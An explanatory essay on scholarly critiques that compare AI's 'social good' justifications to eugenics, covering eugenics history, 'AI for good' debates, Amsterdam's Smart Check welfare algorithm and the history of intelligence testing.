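# Eugenics, the "social good" and who decides: critiques of how AI development justifies itself

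## What eugenics was and what critics say AI shares with it

Eugenics was a movement to improve human populations by influencing who has children. The British scientist Francis Galton named it in 1883. Over the next century, governments in North America and Europe sterilised hundreds of thousands of people on eugenic grounds, and the Nazis used the same ideas to help justify mass murder. Eugenicists said, often sincerely, that their work benefited humanity.

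A loose group of scholars now argues that developers of artificial intelligence (AI) repeat part of this pattern when they justify their work as good for everyone. They say a few people with similar backgrounds are once again deciding what "good" means and sorting others by it. This harsh criticism combines several comparisons, each of which needs its own evidence, and none of them makes much sense without the history of eugenics.

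### What eugenicists proposed

*The Origins of Eugenics*, by Facing History & Ourselves, quotes an early definition in which Galton wrote of giving "the more suitable races or strains of blood" a better chance of prevailing over the less suitable. Two decades later, in *Eugenics* (1904), the text of a lecture to London's Sociological Society, he defined eugenics more mildly as the science of "all influences that improve the inborn qualities of a race" and of those that develop such qualities to the full.

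That left open what counts as an improvement. Galton wanted to keep morals out of the answer as far as possible, and he explained why with a fable. If a philosophic sparrow asked the animals in a zoo to settle on an absolute morality, the hunters and the hunted would never agree. Yet they would all accept that it is better to be healthy than sick, vigorous than weak, and a good specimen of one's kind than a bad one. Galton thought people could likewise disagree about ideals and still list the qualities that everyone except "cranks" would look for: health, energy, ability, manliness and a courteous disposition.

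Galton's fable does not support all the conclusions he drew from it. People may agree that health is desirable without agreeing that manliness is. Soon afterwards he was looking forward to a nation better fitted for its "vast imperial opportunities" and to ways of getting the "useful classes" to have more than their share of children. These were the preferences of a gentleman of his class and country, but Galton presented them as what any sensible person would say. Critics of AI believe the same thing happens today when a standard that people could reasonably contest is treated as neutral.

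The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eugenics* (2014) describes two ways eugenicists acted on such a list. Positive eugenics encouraged people with desirable traits to have children together. American county fairs held "Fitter Family" contests, judging families for prizes much as they judged livestock. Negative eugenics discouraged or prevented other people from having children, sometimes by sterilising them against their will. Many eugenicists believed poverty, vagrancy and prostitution were inherited, and they relied on intelligence tests to decide who was unfit.

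### How it became law

Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, but such laws spread unevenly over the next twenty years. Teaching American History's *Buck v. Bell* (1927), an annotated edition of the Supreme Court decision that changed this, records that a referendum to authorise sterilisation failed in Oregon in 1913 and that Nebraska's governor vetoed a bill the same year. State and federal courts also regularly struck such laws down as cruel or as a denial of equal treatment. Supporters wanted a Supreme Court ruling that would override the lower courts' objections.

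A Virginia statute of 1924 allowed the heads of certain state institutions to order an inmate's sterilisation when they judged it best for the patient and for society. Officials chose Carrie Buck, a young woman in the State Colony for Epileptics and Feeble Minded, and the Supreme Court upheld the order by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that the officials had followed the procedure scrupulously, and that the Court could not say as a matter of law that the legislature was wrong to declare that the operation could serve both patient and public. He argued that a state that may ask its best citizens for their lives may ask a smaller sacrifice of those who "sap the strength of the State". He thought the principle behind compulsory vaccination was broad enough to cover compulsory sterilisation, and added that "three generations of imbeciles are enough".

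Most of Holmes's factual claims were false. Neither Buck nor her mother was feeble-minded, and Buck had apparently become pregnant through rape. The safeguards that impressed Holmes were largely in the hands of people who already favoured sterilisation, including the person who represented Buck at the original hearing.

After the ruling, the annual number of forced sterilisations rose from 230 to almost 2,300, according to American Heritage. Thirty-one states eventually ran programmes, some of them into the 1970s, and sterilised almost 70,000 people, about 20,000 of them in California. The Court has never overturned the decision. Nazi defendants cited it at the Nuremberg trials, according to Encyclopedia Virginia's entry on *Buck v. Bell*.

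Germany went much further. In July 1933 the new Nazi government ordered the sterilisation of people with any of nine conditions it believed were hereditary, including schizophrenia, deafness and severe alcoholism. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Biological State* estimates that there were 400,000 victims. Special courts heard each case, which made the programme appear to follow due process. Nearly all of the country's better-known geneticists, psychiatrists and anthropologists sat on one of these courts at some time. The 1933 law did not itself target Jews, but in 1935 the regime banned marriages between Jews and other Germans. It also killed institutionalised patients whose illnesses it considered incurable, and eventually murdered some six million Jews in the name of the nation's health.

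After the war, eugenics societies changed their names, but sterilisation continued in the United States and elsewhere. In Sweden, a social democratic government introduced a law under which almost 63,000 people were sterilised between the mid-1930s and the mid-1970s, often under pressure from the state, as Lucassen recounts in *A Brave New World* (2010). In recent decades, some philosophers have defended a "liberal eugenics", in which parents may choose their children's genetic traits and the state compels nobody.

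### Why respectable people supported it

Eugenics also had prominent supporters outside Sweden. Eight hundred delegates attended the first international eugenics congress in London in 1912, including Winston Churchill and the former prime minister Arthur Balfour. In *The sinister return of eugenics* (2022), Gray stresses that liberals and socialists attended alongside right-wing racists. The National Library of Medicine lists Alexander Graham Bell, H. G. Wells and the American presidents Theodore Roosevelt and Woodrow Wilson among the movement's supporters.

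The economic historian Thomas Leonard has tried to explain what drew American progressives in particular, the reformers who between about 1890 and 1920 fought for factory safety, shorter hours and a ban on child labour. According to Leonard, in *Mistaking Eugenics for Social Darwinism*, they believed that

- statistical inquiry could find the root causes of social problems;
- society was an organism that came before its individual members, so it could rightfully control them;
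- scientific management of public administration was the way to exercise that control;
- expertise was both necessary and sufficient for governing wisely.

Irving Fisher, a leading economist and a founder of the American Eugenics Society, divided the world into the educated and the ignorant and thought progress required the educated to dominate. Eugenics fitted this outlook well because it replaced each person's own judgement of the social good with an expert's.

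This part of the history bears most directly on AI, but trust in experts does not make a policy eugenic. The same four beliefs also motivated food inspection and limits on working hours. Eugenics added the idea that some people were biologically unfit and that everyone else would be better off without their descendants. Social reform and eugenics sometimes overlapped. Leonard shows progressive economists defending labour laws partly because these would push "unemployable" groups, including Black workers and immigrants, out of the workforce. But reformers did not inevitably adopt the eugenic idea. Lucassen compares six European countries and finds that eugenics gained support where socialists thought of the nation as one body with no room for parasites, as in Sweden, while socialists who blamed poverty on capitalism had little interest in it.

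The movement's supporters were varied and included W. E. B. Du Bois, the Black sociologist and civil rights leader, and the birth control campaigner Margaret Sanger. Opposition came largely from Catholics and conservative Protestants, while geneticists were slow to object. According to work that Leonard cites, Thomas Hunt Morgan was the only prominent Mendelian geneticist before the 1930s to reject the claim that bad heredity produced socially undesirable traits. A more diverse group of supporters would not obviously have saved Carrie Buck, because no one in the process both took her side and had the power to stop it.

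### How people build an AI system

Most of what is now called AI is machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. For example, a foundation that receives thousands of scholarship applications might want software to pick out the promising ones. The developers first choose a goal by deciding what counts as "promising." They then gather data, perhaps the foundation's past applications, and give each one a label, such as "success" if the student finished a degree and "failure" if not. The program predicts each label, compares its prediction with the actual label and adjusts its internal numbers to make later predictions more accurate. Finally, the developers test the program on applications it was not trained on and score it by some measure of success, such as the share of correct predictions.

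Chatbots go through the same stages. Their developers collect huge amounts of text and train a model to predict how each passage continues, using the actual continuation as the label. People or other programs then rate the model's answers, and the developers use those ratings to train it further towards the kind of answer they prefer.

The program adjusts itself automatically, but people choose the goal, the data, the labels and the measure. A student who left university to nurse a dying parent is a "failure" in the foundation's records. More data of the same sort will not correct that, because the program is learning exactly what its makers set it to learn.

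### Four claims about AI and eugenics

When critics call AI eugenic, they may be making any of four claims.

*Descent* is the historical claim that today's ambitions for AI come from eugenics, through particular people, institutions and writings. Letters, memberships and citations can support or refute it. Its main proponents are Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres. Their paper *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), whose title includes an acronym for seven overlapping movements, traces the values behind much of the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century. AGI is a disputed term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks.

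AI can resemble eugenics without descending from it, since a person who has never heard of Galton can still reason as he did. Rua Williams, who teaches user experience design at Purdue University, argues in the book *Disabling Intelligences* (2025) that eugenics separated worthy from unworthy lives and that AI is now separating worthy from unworthy minds. According to Quinn's review essay on the book, also titled *Disabling Intelligences* (2026), Williams uses "metaeugenics" to mean the cultural pressure that leads people to judge even themselves this way. But if eugenic thinking exists throughout a society, finding it in AI shows little about AI in particular. Williams partly concedes this in the interview *Disability and the Metaeugenic Heart of AI*, saying that AI's eugenics problem "is really our eugenics problem".

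The claim about *method* concerns tools, whereas the claim about descent concerns aims. It holds that AI's methods of collecting, sorting and predicting carry over techniques and assumptions from eugenics. Anita Say Chan, an information scholar at the University of Illinois, makes this case in *Predatory Data* (2025). Accounts differ on how strong her thesis is. Her university's announcement, which NCSA republished as *Chan Authors New Book Linking Eugenics, Big Tech*, describes the eugenics movement as foreshadowing the industry's data tactics. Publishers Weekly's review, *Predatory Data*, reports that she calls the data economy a direct product of eugenics. Only this stronger version requires a traceable line from eugenics to the data economy, because a movement can foreshadow later practices without causing them.

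The final claim, *composition*, is that a narrow group makes the choices in AI and that its narrowness shapes the results. Critics differ over which group they mean. The sociologist Ruha Benjamin focuses on the wealthy. In a talk on what she calls the new eugenics, which The Nerd Reich excerpted in *'We can call bullshit on their eugenic futures'*, she describes billionaires who build bunkers and plan private cities as "not reliable stewards of the collective good". Williams points to disabled people's lack of access to development and decisions. Stephen Cave, a philosopher at Cambridge, suggests in *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020) that the industry's reverence for intelligence, a concept long used to justify hierarchies, affects who finds a place in the industry. He offers this as a line of enquiry and takes no side on the science of intelligence. Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist,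 audits the datasets behind AI systems and studies which values AI researchers prioritise, work that is relevant to both method and composition.

Critics often make several of these claims together, but the scholarship software example shows that each can be true without the others. Suppose the foundation began as a eugenics society and inherited from it the wish to shape the next generation, but a broad panel of students, parents and teachers now runs it and has the software draw names by lottery. Then only the claim of descent is true. Suppose instead that the foundation has no such past, but an equally broad panel uses interviews rather than software and decides that clever children are worth more than others and that everyone gains if the money goes only to them. Then only the claim of resemblance is true. In a third case, the panel values every child equally and wants to offer tutoring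 to whoever needs it, but the software estimates each child's prospects from the parents' professions, much as Galton hoped to do with his records of "thriving" families. This foundation uses a method of eugenics without sharing its aim. In the last case, five friends from one rowing club write a simple checklist that gives points for rowing, which they sincerely believe is a sign of perseverance. They owe nothing to Galton and think no less of anyone who cannot row, but applicants whose schools have no boats still lose out.

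## How AI projects and companies define the good

People who justify an AI system by the good it will do usually take four steps. They declare a purpose good, turn it into a target that a computer can work on, such as a category to predict, and choose how to measure success. Then, when someone objects, they cite the purpose. Critics argue that the real disagreements are about the target and the measure, and that a worthy purpose discourages people from examining either. Few of them object to the purposes themselves, such as safer streets or better health.

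*Data Science as Political Action* (Green, 2018) describes a project at the University of Southern California's Center for Artificial Intelligence in Society that set out to predict and prevent the behaviour of "adversarial groups", giving ISIS as an example. The project soon turned to street gangs, and its only publication classified crimes in Los Angeles as gang-related or not. The researchers relied on the city police's own gang data, which Green calls notoriously biased. A program trained on such data scores well, by the usual measure, when its labels match those of the police. When critics said the work could harm minority neighbourhoods, a senior author replied, "It's basic research", which disowned the social good the project had claimed as its purpose.

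"AI for social good" is a popular label. Moore (2019), in *AI for Not Bad*, found web pages on it at Google, Facebook, IBM and Intel, one on "AI for good" at Microsoft, and similar programmes at universities and government bodies. The UN holds an annual AI for Good summit.

### What the word "good" leaves open

Green argues that the field has no working definition of social good and relies on "know it when you see it". He says its practitioners assume that crime and poverty are bad and that anything that reduces them must be good. As a result, the label "social good" covers both projects that hold police officers to account and projects that help them classify crimes. He makes an exception for the research group Mechanism Design for Social Good, which states an aim that others can disagree with, improving access to opportunity for people who have historically lacked it.

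Green doesn't want everyone to adopt one definition of the good, but he worries that if nobody states one, the values of whoever is already in charge will pass as neutral facts. Galton's list of qualities that only "cranks" would reject had the same effect.

His best example is bail. American courts often require defendants to pay money to stay out of jail before trial, so poor people are jailed because they can't pay. Data scientists, senators and others proposed replacing bail with software that estimates whether a defendant will be rearrested or fail to appear in court. Another option is to end both cash bail and pretrial detention. Both proposals are partial reforms, but the case for the software assumes that detention is sound and only the method of choosing whom to detain is flawed. Testing the software's accuracy can't show whether that assumption is right. In July 2018, more than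 100 advocacy groups called for an end to money bail without such software, and in 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, which had long championed the software, withdrew its support.

Green compares the preference for small technical fixes to a "greedy" algorithm, which always takes the best next step and so can settle for a small improvement and miss a much larger one. The comparison is a good warning, but it makes radical reform look a little better than it should, because people disagree about which larger political changes would be best, and a small fix may help a defendant who is in jail now. Green accepts that modest reforms have value under the right conditions, and in *Algorithmic Realism* he still thinks a transformed data science could improve society.

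Moore wrote as a practitioner at the Wadhwani Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an AI-for-good laboratory in Mumbai. He objects to what he calls the domain definition, by which a project is good because it concerns health, poverty or the climate. Palantir, which had built crime prediction systems, partnered with the UN's World Food Programme. Although the partnership was for hunger relief, it caused an outcry among groups concerned with the responsible use of data.

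He proposes a more demanding test, under which a good project should increase what people are able to do, address the conditions that oppress them, and perform at least as well as other uses of similar resources. He imagines a smartphone program that screens babies for birth defects, designed with a West African community that has few doctors. The program might pass if training more medical staff for the same money would have helped less. The comparison with other uses of the money is the most practical part of the test, because a charity might benefit more from replacing its old Windows XP computers than from any machine learning.

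Moore then adds problems with AI in general, including carbon emissions, badly paid data labelling and the collection of personal data that someone may later misuse. He would therefore rename the whole field "AI for not bad". This goes too far, because hospitals also use fossil-fuelled electricity and depend on underpaid staff, and that is no reason to rename medicine. These problems should instead be considered when comparing a project with its alternatives.

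Birhane's objection is more basic. In *AI for Good* (2026), an interview with the AI Now Institute, she says that ending hunger or gender violence requires political will and negotiation, and that technology does not solve such problems. In her view, companies use the "AI for good" label to tell the public that they are doing something good and so cannot be criticised. She would abandon the term. She made much of the same case at the UN's own summit in July 2025. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *AI for social good* (2025), she compared using existing AI on historical and political problems to "building with rotting wood and expecting a palace".

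Taken literally, Birhane's claim about technology is too strong. Hunger has political causes, but it also has causes such as crop disease, which a technical tool might help with. Birhane herself praises small community organisations that build technology for the people around them. She mainly objects to large companies choosing the problem and nobody checking the result. In her slides, *AI for Social Good* (2025), she calls for judging impact by what happens in society instead of by engineering outputs or summit attendance. In the interview, she also asks governments to demand evidence of benefit before they adopt a system, rather than leaving critics to provide evidence of harm, as is usual. Someone who disagrees with all her politics could accept that demand.

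### When the beneficiary is humanity

Company missions use the same framing on a larger scale. OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Its 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Engineers can at least roughly aim at that target and test their progress. But the definition leaves out unpaid work, such as nursing a dying parent, and does not specify who should get the gains. A company could therefore build AGI without benefiting all of humanity. OpenAI's wording allows for this, since it treats ensuring the benefit as a further task beyond building the technology. But the benefit has no comparable definition, and it is hard to know who could report that humanity had not received it.

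In *The New Artificial Intelligentsia* (2024), Benjamin recalls giving a talk on discriminatory algorithms at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in 2016. A mathematician politely agreed that the problem mattered, then assured her that "as AI advances, it will eventually show us how to address these problems". On this view, any harm from AI is a reason to continue the project and never a reason to question it. The prediction may turn out to be true, but it is a poor answer to people whom algorithms are harming now.

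In her 2025 Tanner Lectures at Harvard, Ruha Benjamin accused AI leaders of presenting self-interest as concern for humanity. She said that people treat superintelligence and Mars colonies as bold innovation but dismiss free public transport and affordable housing as impractical. She also argued that algorithmic decisions harm the same marginalised groups that the eugenics movement harmed. The university's newspaper covered the lectures in *Future doesn't have to be dystopian, says Ruha Benjamin*.

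The point about realism is good because the choice of purpose comes before all the technical choices and gets the least scrutiny. The accusation about motives is harder to prove and less important than it looks. Many eugenicists were sincere, yet Carrie Buck was still forcibly sterilised, and a greedy company can make a useful medicine. Shared victims are a reason to look for a shared logic between AI development and eugenics, but poor and marginalised people also lose out under many policies unrelated to eugenics.

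Williams makes a narrower claim that is easier to check. In Quinn's summary, Williams uses the term "Disability Diversion" for cases where developers justify a technology by its benefit to disabled people but did not design it around those people's needs, wishes or advice. The diversion makes a commercial project look charitable, treats disability as something to cure, and gives companies access to disabled people's data.

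Suppose a company defends glasses that record everything by saying they will help blind people, but no blind person helped design them and most of the income comes from advertisers. That would be a Disability Diversion. The term would not apply to glasses that blind users had asked for and tested. A product that is a Disability Diversion might still help some blind people a great deal. The lack of blind people in the design process is a reason to doubt the company's justification, but finding out whether the glasses help requires a trial with blind users.

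### The defenders' answer

Defenders of AI for Good accept more of this than one might expect. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2020), in *How to Design AI for Social Good*, begin by admitting that there is little understanding of what makes AI socially good. Their working definition covers AI that prevents, reduces or resolves problems harming human life or the natural world, or that makes possible "socially preferable" or environmentally sustainable developments. They searched five databases for projects, selected 27 and drew from them seven factors that designers should consider. In plain words, designers should

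- test the essential requirements, such as safety, in small steps from the laboratory outwards, and be ready to stop;
- guard against people gaming the data, as a teacher might by inflating the maths grades that a program uses to spot struggling students;
- fit any intervention to the people who receive it;
- explain the system in terms those people can follow, and be open about its purpose;
- protect privacy and respect consent;
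- treat people fairly in the situation at hand;
- leave people room to make sense of things for themselves.

Two cases show why such advice is useful. IBM trained cancer-care software on synthetic patient records and American medical protocols, and doctors rejected it after it produced misdiagnoses and wrong treatment suggestions. Developers of a system for planning anti-poaching patrols assumed that the ground was fairly flat, and they corrected the routes after field trials exposed the mistake. Other projects in the literature predict septic shock or direct HIV education to homeless young people.

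These projects are the best evidence that social good is more than a slogan. Hardly anyone disputes that doctors should catch septic shock early, so a vague definition of "good" does little harm there, and the main question is whether the software works. The definition matters much more in policing or welfare, where the people affected may disagree with the developers about what would count as an improvement, and "socially preferable" does not specify whose preferences count.

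Floridi and his co-authors call the seven factors necessary but insufficient, warn against using them as a checklist, and say that AI will often be the wrong tool. They leave for later work who should evaluate the factors and with what authority. Green and Birhane consider that the central question.

### What researchers write about benefit

Three studies of research papers give some idea of how often researchers spell out the benefit of their work. The best known, *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), is now mainly of historical interest. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues went through the main sections of 100 highly cited papers sentence by sentence and recorded every quality that the writers presented as desirable. The papers came from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and were published in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019.

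Of the 100 papers, 68 mentioned no societal need, 17 mentioned one without justifying the connection, 11 justified it somewhat, and only 4 did so rigorously. Only 2 referred to any possible harm. Performance appeared as a value in 96% of the papers and novelty in 77%, while none mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. The share of papers with at least one author from a company rose from 24% to 55% over the decade.

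Pairs of readers agreed only moderately on which values a paper expressed but substantially on whether it justified a societal need, so the main numbers are fairly reliable. Their meaning is less clear, because a paper on a faster training method can reasonably leave society out. Most of these papers never claimed to serve society, so they are poor examples of social-good framing. They fit a different worry, that researchers pursue performance for its own sake and others supply a noble purpose later. The sample also predates 2020, when NeurIPS began requiring broader impact statements.

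*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) followed up by automatically applying word lists to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. AI fields such as computer vision still emphasised performance, generalisability and novelty. Mentions of seven of the ten values the team tracked became more common in AI abstracts over the period. The sample is large, but Birhane's team had tried automatic labelling and found that it favoured values that are easy to spot. Abstracts also leave little room for less obvious values.

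In *Whose Good, Whose Place?*, Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles (2026) surveyed 112 papers on AI for social good that is "agentic", meaning it plans, coordinates or acts towards a goal with some independence. They sorted the papers by the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, 17 aims that include ending poverty and protecting the climate.

Eighty-two of the 112 papers named no place where the system would operate. Another 16 claimed a broad or global scope, and 14 named a particular country, city, region or population. The most common goal was peace, justice and strong institutions, with 39 papers, but only one of those named a particular setting. A somewhat larger share of papers on health and the environment did so, although papers on institutions had more reason to, because court systems vary more from place to place than a fever does. Only 28 papers reported any test or use in the real world,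 and 5 of those were field deployments.

Two language models did much of the labelling using only titles and abstracts, though one author also labelled 50 papers and the team checked by hand whether each of the 112 papers mentioned a place. Some papers may well name one later in the text. It is also normal for early work to be theoretical, and testing an unready system on disaster victims would be worse than not testing it. Still, if a paper promises better institutions without naming any, no particular group can object that it doesn't want them.

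### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam specified both the people and the problem its Smart Check system concerned, and it consulted widely. Birhane told the UN summit that the city "did everything right" and still failed. Smart Check is a good test of the argument because the city released the model and much of the data.

Amsterdam began designing its welfare AI in 2019, the year a national scandal broke over the Dutch government's use of an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. The government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, and it resigned over the scandal in 2021. In Amsterdam, caseworkers sent suspicious welfare applications to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit people at home, and more than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. These details come from a joint investigation by MIT Technology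 Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, which the Pulitzer Center republished as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

In its *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register (the title is a machine translation of a word closer to "investigation-worthiness"), the city wrote that it wanted to reduce needless investigations, have fewer residents in debt because of benefits they should not have received, and keep welfare affordable. Officials projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

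Amsterdam's welfare fraud model was meant to predict which applications were "investigation-worthy". Developers trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, using 15 pieces of information such as a person's assets and earlier benefits. They left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them such as postcodes. But the labels came from past investigators' judgements, which the city admitted were partly subjective. The sample was also lopsided, with more than half of the training cases counted as investigation-worthy, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of the people they dealt with, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

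The city then had to decide how to measure fairness. Lighthouse calculated four common measures for the first version of the model, comparing applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

| Measure | What it asks | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the group does the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | Of the people it flags, what share does it flag wrongly? | 39.6% | 33.3% |
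| False positive share | What share of the whole group does it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Of the people who need no investigation, what share does it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Three of these measures make the model look unfair to foreigners, and the false discovery rate makes it look unfair to the Dutch. The false positive share equals the share flagged multiplied by the false discovery rate, so for Dutch applicants 34.6% × 39.6% gives 13.7%. If the model keeps flagging one group more often, the city can equalise the false positive shares only by letting the false discovery rates differ. It chose to equalise the false positive share, reasoning that each group should bear the same burden of wrongful investigation. This choice is defensible, but it is a moral judgement that can't be derived from the mathematics.

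In early tests in 2022, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals. To correct the model's bias, developers reweighted the training data. Among past cases labelled worth investigating, they gave non-Western applicants less weight and Western applicants more, and they did the reverse among the other cases. The gap between nationality groups nearly vanished, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

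Amsterdam has a Participation Council of 15 members, including welfare recipients and their advocates. Its feedback persuaded the city to drop age and several other variables, but in March 2022, after six months of discussion, the council wrote that "such an experiment affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It argued that the method was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead with the project, which its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, later said there had been "too much emotion" in the Participation Council. City councillors heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

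In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. It flagged more people than before, although it was meant to flag fewer, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed a closer look. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than foreigners. In November the alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project, which had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The register entry, last edited in September 2025, marks the system as out of use but still lists its advantages as equal treatment, effectiveness and proportionality.

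The technical failure began with the target. The model was trained on labels from old investigations, so it learned to copy old judgements, and it probably learned to expect too many suspicious cases because the sample was full of them. Lighthouse thinks a higher threshold for flagging people would have dealt with the excess, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The measurement step worked better than critics tend to acknowledge. As Floridi and his colleagues recommend, the city ran a limited trial, which showed that the earlier tests had been too optimistic, and stopped before the model could affect many more people.

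Birhane concludes that the algorithm "could not tackle, again, inherently social issues". The trial doesn't quite support that, because it showed only that this model was inaccurate and biased, and a better one might have passed. The council's objection would have applied to a better model too. The political failure was that the city treated an objection to the project as advice on how to carry it out. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare and had not applied. Similar techniques could have served that purpose, but nobody had proposed it when the work began.

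Dropping the model did not make welfare fair either. The city went back to caseworkers whose bias it had measured but not corrected, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said the council had always considered the old system discriminatory too.

Smart Check estimated whether an application contained errors. It did not rank applicants by their worth or heredity, and nobody suggested that Amsterdam would be better off without them or their children, so the project was not eugenic. The city did treat poor people as suspects, but Dutch welfare offices were spying on claimants' private lives in the 1980s without any algorithm. "Paternalistic" is a better word for part of the project, since officials overrode people's stated wishes partly for their own good. The rest was ordinary enforcement, meant to avoid paying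 benefits to people who did not qualify. The project resembled Buck's case in one respect, because officials in both relied on a careful procedure whose safeguards were mostly in the hands of people who already favoured going ahead. Amsterdam differed in publishing its methods, testing them on a small scale and stopping when the results were bad.

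## Intelligence as a measure of human worth

Intelligence testers judged how good a person's mind was, whereas Amsterdam's officials judged whether a welfare application contained errors. Many of the testers thought their results also showed who should govern, enter the country and have children. Critics say the field of AI inherited this way of thinking along with the word "intelligence".

Cave calls intelligence a "thick" concept, a philosopher's term for one that both describes and judges. Calling a woman generous, for example, describes how she treats people and also praises her for it. Cave argues that part of the judgement in "intelligent" has long been that clever people ought to be in charge.

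### How a description became a ranking

Cave traces this judgement back to Aristotle, who thought that some people were natural rulers and others natural slaves, and that the rulers had more reason. He also thought that men had more reason than women, and that men who worked with their minds had more than men who worked with their hands, so his theory favoured people like himself. For most of the next two thousand years, Europeans valued piety above cleverness and justified their kings by God's will or by inheritance. The older idea returned in the seventeenth century because it suited republicans, who wanted talent to replace birth as the qualification for office, and colonial powers, who wanted a justification for governing other people's countries.

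In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), Galton set out to show that people inherit their mental ability and that it determines their success in life. He had "no patience" with the claim that babies are born much alike, according to a New York Review of Books review of Kathryn Paige Harden's *The Genetic Lottery*. But success runs in families for other reasons too, since a judge's son inherits his father's money and social connections as well as his mental ability.

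In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet devised the first test that resembled a modern intelligence test. It used a series of short reasoning tasks to find children who had fallen so far behind that they needed special education. Binet expressed the result as a "mental age" and did not intend it for fine-grained rankings.

In 1916 Lewis Terman of Stanford University published the Stanford-Binet, a longer version of Alfred Binet's intelligence test. He also developed the "intelligence quotient", or IQ, a term that the German psychologist William Stern had coined. It was originally a child's mental age divided by actual age and multiplied by 100, so an eight-year-old who did as well as a typical ten-year-old had an IQ of 125. Terman believed IQ measured innate ability. He called it "entirely gratuitous" to think that children from cultured homes did better merely because of their upbringing,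 and insisted that their heredity was better. He also predicted that testing would reveal "enormously significant racial differences", and he worried that people he considered inferior were having too many children.

Binet wanted to find children who needed help, while Terman used much the same tasks to identify people he considered inferior. The tasks don't determine how the results should be used.

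IQ soon became a measure of greatness as well. Menke (2026), in *What Your Words Say About Your IQ*, describes how Terman's colleague Catharine Cox assigned IQs to 301 eminent historical figures in 1926. She and her colleagues read biographies, letters and early writings, and estimated each person's IQ from how early they had done things that children normally do later. She then raised the estimates where records were thin, reasoning that raters could not give credit for achievements they could not see. This adjustment raised Newton's estimate for young adulthood from 170 to 190. Cox warned that the uncertainty was large, but popular books repeated her numbers as if they were test scores.

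In the First World War, psychologists tested 1.75 million US Army recruits, the largest early use of intelligence testing. Carl Brigham of Princeton used the results in *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923), which ranked "Nordic" people highest in intelligence and Black Americans lowest, with southern and central Europeans in between but closer to the bottom. He also created the first SAT, the American college entrance test, and according to Cave he meant it to keep the leading universities mostly white. Later in life Brigham admitted that his whole analysis of inherited racial difference was baseless. By then, Cave says, it had contributed to stricter immigration laws that kept out many eastern and central European Jews as Nazism was gaining strength.

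### What the tests can and cannot show

Cave adds that this history does not discredit intelligence testing as a whole, and he is right to make that distinction. Brigham's conclusions were false, but other testers may still measure something real.

Asher (2026) explains in *It's rigged* that testers now set the IQ scale so that the average score is 100 and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. An IQ score is therefore a position relative to other people. If everyone became much better at the tests, testers would reset the average to 100 and someone would still have the lowest score.

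People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is the main evidence that the tests capture something general. Statisticians can extract what a varied set of tests has in common, which they call the g factor. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Richard Haier*, the psychologist Richard Haier says this factor usually accounts for about half of the variation in scores, and he denies that it is a statistical artefact. Asher objects that intelligence also depends on creativity, empathy and common sense, which IQ leaves out. Both may be right, since a real common factor can still omit much of what people value in a mind.

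Terman's belief that scores show innate ability has weaker support. In Romania, researchers randomly assigned some children from badly neglected orphanages to foster care and left others there. According to the New York Review article, the fostered children's IQs rose compared with those of the children who stayed. Genes may also matter, but a low score can result from neglect.

Abandoning the tests has drawbacks too. In the 1970s a group of Black parents took California to court over IQ testing, and the case ended with a ban on giving the tests to any Black student in the state. Forty years later, some of the families it was meant to protect said in Radiolab's *G* (2019) that the ban discriminated against their children.

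### Cave's five suggestions about AI

Cave suggests that the old judgement may still affect how people think about AI in five ways:

- People in AI treat intelligence as the source of everything valuable.
- An industry that prizes brilliance loses people from groups that others stereotype as less brilliant.
- People associate intelligence with mastering nature, so they expect clever machines to fix the climate and feel less need to change how they live.
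- People associate intelligence with the professional classes, so they worry about lawyers' jobs and overlook the poorer people whom algorithms are likelier to harm.
- People fear that cleverer machines will enslave them because they have absorbed the idea that the clever should rule.

Cave's best example of exaggerating the value of intelligence is a 2014 article in which Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote that "everything that civilization has to offer is a product of human intelligence". An open letter with some 8,000 signatures repeated the claim. Cave points out that people in most earlier periods would have thought it false, and that even Galton believed great achievements also required zeal and hard work. The claim is an exaggeration unless "intelligence" covers every human talent, including kindness and courage. But someone can exaggerate the value of intelligence without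 ranking people by it.

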